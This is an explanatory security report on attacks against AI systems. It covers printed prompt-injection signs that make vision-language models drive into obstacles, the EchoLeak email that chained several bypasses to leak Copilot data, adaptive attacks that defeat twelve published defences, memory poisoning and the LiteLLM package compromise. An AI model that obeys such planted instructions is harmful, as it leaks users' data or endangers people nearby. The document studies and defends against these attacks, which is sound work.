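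Memory doesn't fully explain the cars' resistance, though, because the car without it withstood all six attacks and the car that failed twice had it. The calculation also treats each chance as independent, whereas a sticker that fools a camera at one distance may be more likely to fool it at the next. The road tests took place only at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, and they measured what the car displayed, not whether it braked. They are still good evidence that laboratory success rates overstate the danger of hidden signs. Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the cars, so the low success rate doesn't show that the cars would resist those.

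### Written signs that a model obeys

Some experimental robots and vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text and can write a plan of action. The model can read any words in view, so a sign can carry a prompt injection, just as an email to an AI office assistant can. The attack works only if the model reads the sign correctly, unlike stickers that make a model misread a sign.

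Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used a language model to suggest short commands, tried them on images of the scene, and then searched for the most effective colours. They tested printed signs bearing these commands on a small robot car with another vehicle directly in its path, where the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o's decision was to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign to one side. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the corresponding figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. One GPT-4o answer mentioned the risk of a collision but still interpreted the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as meaning that it was safe to go.

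Wording mattered more than appearance. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, attacks using well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for poorly chosen words in optimised colours. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised the success rate to 72.8%.

Less careful attacks also work, but less often. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, put 20 ordinary printed notes in photographs of a robot's fruit-sorting table, without searching for the best wording or colours. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL. Spelling out the whole sorting rule in the robot's instructions did not protect it, and the rate for Gemini rose to 41.2%. The trials used still images, so they measured the robot's plan and not the movement of its arm.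 Both experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and results differed so much between models that the percentages can't be assumed to hold for newer ones.

Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every attack by covering all text in the image before the model saw it. Instructing the model to ignore written commands stopped 75 to 100% of attacks, depending on the model. A sorting robot may be able to work without reading, but a car has to read road signs. In the edited street scenes of *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because a billboard advertisement read "TURN RIGHT", and in another scene it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. Covering all text would prevent the wrong turn, but it would also keep the model from reading the closure sign. Burbano and colleagues similarly note that accepting commands only from known people may suit a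 home but not a street where a stranger has to direct traffic around an accident. The vehicle has to judge whether a sign applies to it, which a simple text filter can't do.

### Adversarial training, and defences that failed

The standard defence against altered images is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the most harmful changes they can find. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set it out as two nested problems:

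min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's adjustable numbers. The change to the image is δ, and S is the set of changes the developer permits. The loss L is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the permitted change to each image that makes the loss largest. The outer part adjusts the model to reduce the average of these losses.

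Software changes an image in several small steps that each raise the model's loss, and brings the image back within the limit if a step exceeds it. It then trains the model on the altered image with the correct label. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

Tests on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, usually let an attacker change each pixel value by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares accuracy on ordinary images (clean accuracy) with accuracy under attack (robust accuracy). One of the stronger protected models it covers has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy, while the ordinary reference model has 93.58% clean accuracy. In 1,000 unaltered photographs, the protected model would make about 212 mistakes and the ordinary one about 64. Recognising road signs is simpler than sorting photographs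 into ImageNet's thousand categories, so the defence may reduce accuracy less there. But if attacks are rare, it could easily cause more errors in cars than it prevents.

A sticker also falls outside the permitted set because it can turn a white pixel black, a change of 255 levels. Developers can instead train against stickers of a given size, but they must choose the kind of change in advance.

Robust accuracy is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Many early defences seemed strong because they made the gradient useless to the attacker, although the misleading images still existed. Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's probabilities, failed once Carlini and Wagner changed the quantity their attack optimised. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven relied on unusable gradients,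 and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. They used smooth approximations for steps that blocked the gradient and averaged over any random choices a defence made. The 13 defences Tramèr and colleagues defeated came later, so publishing the earlier failures had not solved the problem.

Adversarial training held up much better in these re-examinations. Researchers now usually measure it with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test. A fixed test can still miss a weakness specific to a new defence, so the 62.12% above is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

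### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that changes to an image within a stated size limit won't alter the classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) develops the method, which makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions still overlap heavily, so the share of copies that receive each answer can't change much.

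The certified radius R is the size of change within which the answer is sure to stay the same:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The strength of the noise is σ. The probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label is pA, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

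R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64

The radius is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from white to black changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. This far exceeds the radius of 0.64, so the certificate would not cover even a one-pixel sticker that made this change. If the change is spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the radius allows each value to change by less than half a level on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

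The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. It applies to the classifier, so the detector could still miss the sign. Software estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so it has to use cautious bounds, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. Other kinds of noise give guarantees for other kinds of change, as *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains, but developers still have to choose one beforehand. More noise can widen the radius, but it also blurs details that the classifier needs. Smoothing is also slow. With 1,000 copies per frame, a camera taking 20 frames a second would need 20,000 classifications every second.

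### Maps, other sensors and earlier frames

A car can also check its camera against other information, such as a map that still records a stop sign after someone has covered it with stickers or sawn through the post. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 car brands they identified as offering sign recognition combine the camera with any other source. Their test signs stood on a rooftop that no map covered, so the results don't show how much a map would help.

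How much it helps to check a camera against a map depends on how the car combines the two. Suppose each misses 10% of signs, independently. A car that accepts a sign from either source misses 1%, while a car that requires both to agree misses 19%. But if each source independently reports a false sign 1% of the time, the first car accepts one nearly 2% of the time and the second only 0.01%. A designer could have the car slow down when either source gives a lower limit but speed up only when both give a higher one. False signs could still make that car brake suddenly. The car also can't always trust the map over the camera, because the map won't show a road closure that began an hour ago.

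Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser pulses, are of little use for reading signs but can detect obstacles. In the robot car experiment, a separate brake triggered by measured distance would probably have prevented the collision, as long as the language model couldn't switch it off. Burbano and colleagues did not test such a brake. Researchers have also fooled radar and lidar, so extra sensors help most when an attacker can't deceive them all with the same object.

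Comparing frames offers limited protection, because the same sticker is in all of them. If each frame has an 84.8% chance of being misclassified, as in the drive-by test, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong about 97% of the time, even if the errors were independent. Voting is useful against brief errors, such as those caused by a flash of sunlight.

Accidental interference can also be brief or lasting. Glare that lasts a second does little harm if the car has already recognised the sign, but dirt on the lens affects every frame. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a deliberate equivalent of dirt, a dotted sticker that the attacker puts on the camera instead of the sign. If the dirt was there from the start, the car has no clean earlier frames to use, and a second camera on the same car may be just as dirty. Fog can weaken cameras and lidar together.

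Adversarial training and smoothing offer little protection against these problems, because heavy glare or a faded sign changes the image far more than either defence allows for. Training on noisy images may help with grainy night-time images. For the other conditions, developers need pictures of dirty, faded and badly lit signs, and a separate test score for each condition. Maps and sign maintenance help with worn signs as well as stickers. Researchers at the security company McAfee used a two-inch strip of black tape to make an older Tesla camera system misread a speed limit by 50 mph. A road crew could easily mistake the tape for ordinary damage, but replacing the sign would fix the problem even if nobody suspected an attack.

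## EchoLeak, an email that could make Microsoft's assistant leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. The attack took effect when the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, even if they hadn't opened the email or clicked on anything. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak, and its public identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

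Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs made its findings public. In the advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, told customers they did not need to do anything, and recorded no exploitation.

According to the discoverers' account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), an attacker could have obtained anything in the text Copilot was working with, including the conversation so far, the emails, files and Teams chats it had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation three days after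 the disclosure (GCVE, 2025). These reports are reassuring, but they depend largely on Microsoft, which ran the service. A victim would have had little to report, because the theft would have looked like an image that failed to load.

### Where each boundary failed

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that before it answers, software searches the organisation's material for passages related to the question and adds them to the text that the language model reads. The search also covered emails from strangers. Aim Labs wrote one long email about many workplace subjects, so that many questions would each match some part of it.

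The table combines Ravia's account with the case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*.

| Boundary | Protection | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Between outside email and the model | A classifier that looked for prompt injections | The email read like a request to an employee and never mentioned AI |
| Between outside text and private data | No effective separation | The model read both together and followed the email's instruction to pick out sensitive details |
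| Between Copilot's answer and outside websites | A filter that removed outside links | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| Between showing an answer and sending data | A user normally has to click a link | The browser fetched an image automatically, and the image's address contained the data |
| Between the browser and unapproved sites | A list of approved sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
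| Between an answer and its sources | Copilot normally named the emails it used | The email contained an instruction not to mention it |

Several of these protections are ordinary web security measures that Microsoft could repair one by one. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. That blocks this attack chain, but the model may still follow the next planted instruction. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw with the same score, a similar description and, again, no known exploitation (STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025). The public description is too short to show whether the two flaws had the same cause.

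The six boundaries were a weaker defence in depth than they might seem, because Aim Labs could study each one in turn until it found a way past, and then put all the bypasses into one email.

### Why a language model can follow the wrong text

The channel that a model's instructions share with the material it works on is a single sequence of tokens. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write what an agent has in front of it at step t as:

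Hₜ = (s, u, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here, s is the operator's instructions, u is the user's task, the a terms are the agent's earlier actions, and the o terms are what its tools returned, such as emails and web pages. The agent draws its next action from probabilities that depend on all of Hₜ, so an attacker who controls part of one o term can change the probability of every later action.

Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give priority to the operator and the user. But the marks are also tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that no other software enforces. Databases can prevent SQL injection by accepting commands and data separately, but a language model can't treat an email as mere data, because it has to interpret the email to summarise it.

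Wording alone may not reveal which text is malicious, either. Ravia points out that the instructions in the EchoLeak email could easily pass as instructions for the employee. An honest colleague might also ask someone to gather the confidential files on a project. The EchoLeak email differed in who sent it and where the information would go, but a classifier that judges only the text doesn't take either into account.

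### Private data, outside text and a way out

In a post that shares the title of Ravia's report, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", blamed EchoLeak on what he calls the "lethal trifecta". A system becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. Taking away any one of them prevents this kind of theft, at a price:

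- Without private data, Copilot would be a general chatbot that couldn't answer questions about the user's own work.
- Without outside text, it couldn't summarise a customer's complaint. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot in certain contexts, and they note that it might then ignore relevant information.
- Without a way out, an assistant that only answers questions would lose little more than outside images and links. An agent whose job is to reply to email couldn't do the job at all.

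Blocking the routes by which data can leave is usually the best tradeoff for a question-answering assistant, but EchoLeak shows how easily a designer can overlook one. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, yet its answers could leak data as soon as a browser displayed them.

Meta turned the same idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, which *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) covered that November. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's, because an agent can do damage without sending any data. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives the example of an email that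 asks an assistant to delete all the user's emails. Even an agent with only two of the properties can do harm. For example, an agent that reads web pages and posts publicly, but has no access to private data, could publish an attacker's false claims.

Least privilege reduces the damage by degrees. If an agent sorts invoices, the operator can give it access to only one folder, let it read but not delete, and limit whom it can write to. *CARI* (2026) lists Progent, a system for setting such limits on an agent's tools, among the current defences. A general assistant is harder to restrict because it needs broad access to be useful to its owner. In EchoLeak, an outsider with no right to read the files used the assistant's access to them. Ravia therefore argues that the limits should also depend on where an instruction came from, so that an email from outside the organisation can't direct the model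 to internal data.

Human approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to understand, such as a payment to a new recipient. It would probably not have helped with EchoLeak, where the harmful act was displaying an answer. If an agent asks for approval every few minutes, people are likely to stop reading the requests. The software also has to verify that the approval came from a person. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a weakness of this kind in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could forge a click to start one of nine built-in tasks, and could use this to make the assistant read the user's Gmail. This happened silently if the user had switched on a mode that let the assistant act without asking.

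### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often compare defences on AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, banking, travel and chat tools. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The attacks are placed where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), software then checks the result, such as whether money has moved, so the score does not depend on another language model's judgement.

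He and colleagues ran five sets of pre-written attacks on AgentDojo, each on 420 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. Their agent was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Such attacks are static, meaning they don't change in response to the defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapt. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the twelve mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model misbehave, and the others address prompt injection. The attacks repeatedly proposed wordings, scored how close each came to success, and used the promising ones to write the next batch. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

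The table compares the two experiments. The adaptive figures come from Nasr and colleagues, who used different models and set-ups, so the size of the jump in each row is only a rough guide.

| Defence | How it works | Static attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under static attack | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 44.5% | |
| Spotlighting | Separates trusted and outside text with special marks | 29.1% | 43.3% | Over 95% |
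| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 17.1% | 49.1% | Over 95% |
| PromptGuard | A classifier blocks suspicious text | 10.3% | 25.5% | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A classifier blocks suspicious text | 3.3% | 33.8% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 3.9% | 37.7% | 95% |

The classifiers stopped many static attacks, but with a serious drawback for the user. When PromptGuard flags an email, the agent loses all of it, including the part it needed. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also discard more legitimate mail. Many injections that got past classifiers in the adaptive tests contained nothing obviously harmful.

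Attacks on the MELON defence succeed more often when the attacker knows how it works. MELON runs the agent with and without the user's request and assumes that outside text caused any action that appears in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know this. An attacker who knows it can write an injection that takes effect only in the run with the user's request, which raised the success rate to 95%.

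Training models to ignore injected text did no better. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, but attacks found by adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude, as earlier research on altered images did, that training on a fixed set of attacks protects mainly against that set, and that only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness.

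More than 500 human attackers took part in an online competition. Collectively, they succeeded in every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

These tests are deliberately harsh. The attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts, and when attacking classifiers they could see the confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's Copilot sees no such scores, but may be able to buy the same product and practise on their own account, and needs only one email that works. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. But their results show that none of these defences should be treated as sufficient for an assistant that can read confidential files and send data out.

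### When a larger set of attacks trains a weaker agent

Before release, developers often run an automated tool against their own agent, collect the injections that work and train the agent to resist them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported a surprising finding by He and colleagues that agents trained with the tool that found more working attacks were easier to hijack.

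The researchers ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a Qwen3-4B agent on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the agent on each collection by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

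He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with training by example. PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four settings, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Apart from the gap of eight tasks, the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40, and one of them favoured PISmith. The Llama half of the experiment is also little evidence about the effect of quantity, because the two collections were nearly the same size (1,783 injections against 1,671).

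They attribute this to the tools repeating themselves. Rewarding a tool for every success does not push it to abandon a trick that works, such as a false notice that the user's task is already complete. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent might then see thousands of versions of a few tricks and remain vulnerable to others.

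PIPETTE, the researchers' alternative, adds a reward for new techniques:

Reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails. E is a language model's grade, from 0 to 1, of how fully the techniques already collected explain the new injection. A working injection that only rewords an old trick might have an E of 0.9 and score 0.1, while one that uses a new trick and has an E of 0.1 would score 0.9.

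PIPETTE collected 8,299 injections on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools, and the agents trained on its collections were the most robust in all four settings. So a large collection does no harm in itself. But a developer's claim to have trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks means little unless the developer also shows how much those attacks differ.

The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. He and colleagues tested the result with attacks that could revise their wording up to about 250 times per task. The more effective of two search methods gave these success rates on the same 40 tasks:

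| Model | Without added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | | 10.0% |

The agents also remained useful. Without an attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 93.81% of its tasks before the training and 92.78% after it. The 40 tasks were hard to defend because the team chose cases where simple attacks had already worked on unprotected Qwen3-4B.

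A stronger attacker would probably do better, though. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, using public instructions that took no account of how PIPETTE works. Meta SecAlign let through 12.5% of attacks in this test and 96% in the one by Nasr and colleagues. Differences between the models may explain part of that gap, but a low figure means little without a description of the attacker. PIPETTE also collected its training attacks against the original agent, before the defensive training began, so it still trains on a fixed set, though a more varied one.

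### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, assumes that planted text will sometimes fool a language model, and arranges the system so that a fooled model can do little. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models: a privileged model that plans the work and never reads outside text, and a quarantined model that reads outside text but has no tools.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of a CaMeL plan, in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a team channel and write to him that a meeting is at 3pm.

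1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a small program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and labels them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. The address inherits the untrusted label.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks the recipient's label against a policy written in code, and allows or refuses the action.

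An instruction planted in the channel to forward the company's files has no effect, because the plan has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one. At worst, the model can return the attacker's address as Bob's. A policy against writing to untrusted recipients would block that message, but it would also block a message to Bob's real address, which came from the same channel and has the same label. CaMeL can then ask the user to confirm, as TechSpot describes, but this gives the user back some of the work they wanted to hand over.

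On AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average success rate of static attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 1.7%. The agent's task completion fell from 60 to 56 of 97 tasks without an attack, and from 44.5% to 37.1% under attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 13.5% to 1.3%, and the number of tasks completed without an attack rose from 39 to 40. These small models failed many tasks even without CaMeL, so a more capable model might lose more or less performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance.

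CaMeL was not among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Its main protection should resist clever wording better than a classifier, because the privileged model fixes the plan without reading the attacker's text. But an attacker could still influence the values that fill the plan. For example, a planted message could make the quarantined model report the wrong meeting time, and a policy that checks only the recipient would not catch the error. EchoLeak would also be a hard case. If the quarantined model read the outside email and the private files together, its answer could still contain the image link. The interpreter would have to treat displaying an outside image as sending data, and apply a policy to it.

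The loss of usefulness is greatest when a task depends on what a document contains. An assistant that has to do whatever a manager's email asks can't plan its actions before reading the email. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which researchers from companies and universities acknowledge that their designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A bank could use such a design for a fixed set of customer requests, but it would suit a general office assistant less well.

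Policies also take work to write. CaMeL checks each action only when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a long plan may therefore fail at its last step, after using a lot of time and computing power. Their extension checks the whole plan before it starts, against rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path so the privileged model can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

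### Instructions that stay in memory, and attacks in the wild

Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. In memory poisoning, planted text gets the assistant to save an instruction, which can take effect weeks later, after the original page or email is gone. Deleting the note removes the instruction because memory poisoning, unlike poisoned training data, doesn't change the model's parameters.

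In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious web page planted a memory that made the app send the user's later conversations to a server he controlled. Constantin's July 2026 round-up of research on agents also covers poisoned memory.

The Rule of Two applies within a session, so memory weakens it. An agent might read an untrusted web page on Monday with no access to private files, then open private files on Tuesday without reading any outside text. Each session looks safe on its own, but if the agent saved a note containing an instruction from the web page, that instruction carries over into Tuesday's work. It would be sensible to record where each note came from and to treat notes based on outside text as untrusted in every later session. Asking the user before saving a note would also help, if the request shows the note's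 full text.

Most of the public evidence on prompt injection comes from researchers. Willison wrote that EchoLeak extended a kind of data theft already seen in a dozen products, but a flaw in a product does not mean that anyone has used it to steal a customer's data. People have also used injections outside tests, sometimes for petty ends. In July 2025 Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research preprints, meant to make AI reviewers give favourable assessments. Nobody can infer the true number of attacks from such discoveries, because the only sign of a successful injection may be an odd answer.

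### Repairing the flaw or containing it

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, complained of "alarmingly little progress" in the two and a half years before CaMeL. He thought developers should assume that injections will succeed and limit what can happen afterwards. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, also welcomed CaMeL as an apparently important advance, and quoted a description of it as a break with "the failed strategy of having AI models police themselves".

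Developers who rely on training and monitoring can reply that no useful system is free of risk. People open fraudulent emails too, and companies manage this with filters, staff training and limits on payments. The PIPETTE results support part of this argument, since successful attacks fell sharply with almost no loss of usefulness. Ravia says that detecting emails like the one in EchoLeak is inherently difficult but not impossible, and recommends monitoring the system while it runs. His company sells a product that does this, so it stands to gain from the recommendation.

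Much of the disagreement turns on how many attempts an attacker gets and how much one success costs. Suppose a well-trained assistant follows one malicious email in 1,000, and an attacker writes to 5,000 employees. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

One attack in 1,000 succeeding may be acceptable for an assistant that can only draft replies for a person to check, but the same rate would make a leak nearly certain for one that can reach a hospital's patient records and send data out unsupervised. Better training could reduce the rate further, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it to everyone, so the attempts are no longer independent.

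The evidence so far favours containment wherever a single successful attack would be serious. Training and classifiers are still worth adding, since they stop careless attacks and so leave fewer for containment to block. They can't yet replace containment, because nobody has shown that a model trained to ignore injections can resist a determined attacker who knows how it works.

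## LiteLLM, a tampered software package

Developers write only a small part of the code in an AI application. They get the rest as packages, ready-made software that an installer downloads from a public index, and each package may depend on others that are downloaded with it. LiteLLM, a package for the programming language Python, provides a single interface to more than 100 language-model services, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Developers can use it to switch from one company's model to another's with little rewriting. Organisations can also run it as a gateway, a server that passes on all their requests to models. Either way, it often runs on machines that hold the keys to paid models, databases and cloud accounts.

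People and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times in a typical week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI with added code that stole credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems).

### How the attackers gained the right to publish

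The attack began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks software for known security flaws. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company SOCRadar, traces the attack to an access token that an automated agent stole from the Trivy project in late February. Aqua only partly replaced its credentials, and a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish malicious copies of Trivy on 19 March.

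LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, the automatic series of steps that tests and packages each release. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses that let a malicious scanner do so much damage. First, the pipeline didn't specify which version of Trivy to install. Second, all its steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read settings intended for other steps, including the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Third, those credentials worked until someone replaced them. The scanner didn't need the credentials, so least privilege would have kept it from reading them.

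Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, present this as their current understanding, but it doesn't fully match other findings. JFrog found that LiteLLM's build script installed Trivy through Apt, a standard installer for Linux, yet Apt is not among the channels that BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* lists as having carried malicious copies of Trivy. BoostSecurity considers the exact machine and channel unconfirmed. What happened next is clearer. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the attackers apparently bypassed the normal release process and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. The public source code stayed clean, so anyone reviewing it would have found nothing wrong.

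### How long the versions were available, and how many people downloaded them

PyPI's records show that it quarantined the tampered LiteLLM files 2 hours 32 minutes after they were uploaded, and that they were downloaded more than 119,000 times. These are the best figures, because PyPI both distributed the files and blocked them. Press reports commonly gave about three hours and 47,000 downloads.

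The figure of three hours for how long the malicious versions were available is only slightly too long. The first version appeared at 10:39 UTC, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38, which matches that figure. LiteLLM's own figure of about 40 minutes is much too short. According to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the engineer who discovered the attack could still download version 1.82.8 at 11:58. PyPI records its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58 if counted from the first version.

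The figure of 47,000 downloads comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which counted 46,996 but assumed that the versions had been available for only 46 minutes. That is about 1,020 downloads a minute, compared with an average of about 780 over PyPI's longer period. The lower count is therefore incomplete but compatible with PyPI's.

Neither figure is a count of compromised machines. An automated build may download the same package many times a day, and a researcher may download a file without running it, as the FutureSearch engineer did at 11:58. But a developer can copy one download to hundreds of servers. Whether the malicious code ran also depended on the version. In 1.82.7, it ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, while 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if no program uses LiteLLM. In FutureSearch's count, 14,532 downloads, or 31%, were of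 1.82.7, the less dangerous version.

Nobody has published a reliable number of victims. SOCRadar says in its headline that the LiteLLM attack exposed more than 2,500 companies, but its analysis points mostly to Trivy. Of the 2,188 organisations in its detailed records, 2,085 appeared before 24 March, so at most 103 could have been first exposed through LiteLLM. SOCRadar also warns that the records show potential exposure, not confirmed theft.

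### What the code tried to steal

The malicious code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to other computers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address the attackers had chosen to resemble LiteLLM's. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers managed together, the code also tried to install a program on every server so that the attackers could return. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) gives the full list. SOCRadar adds that the code looked for keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

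Removing the package doesn't undo the theft, because a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the operation. In version 1.82.8, the startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched another copy in turn. This created about 11,000 processes and froze the FutureSearch engineer's laptop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, at first attributed the processes to its own normal activity, but identified the malware 27 minutes after the investigation began. If the laptop hadn't frozen, the theft could have continued for much longer.

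### How one weakness reached other people's applications

At 10:58 that morning, six minutes after the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, the code editor Cursor started a plugin that depended on the package. The installer fetched the newest version without the engineer choosing to install it. The engineer's own project used an older version and was safe. Reviewing that project's code would not have revealed the danger, because the malicious package arrived through another tool on the same computer.

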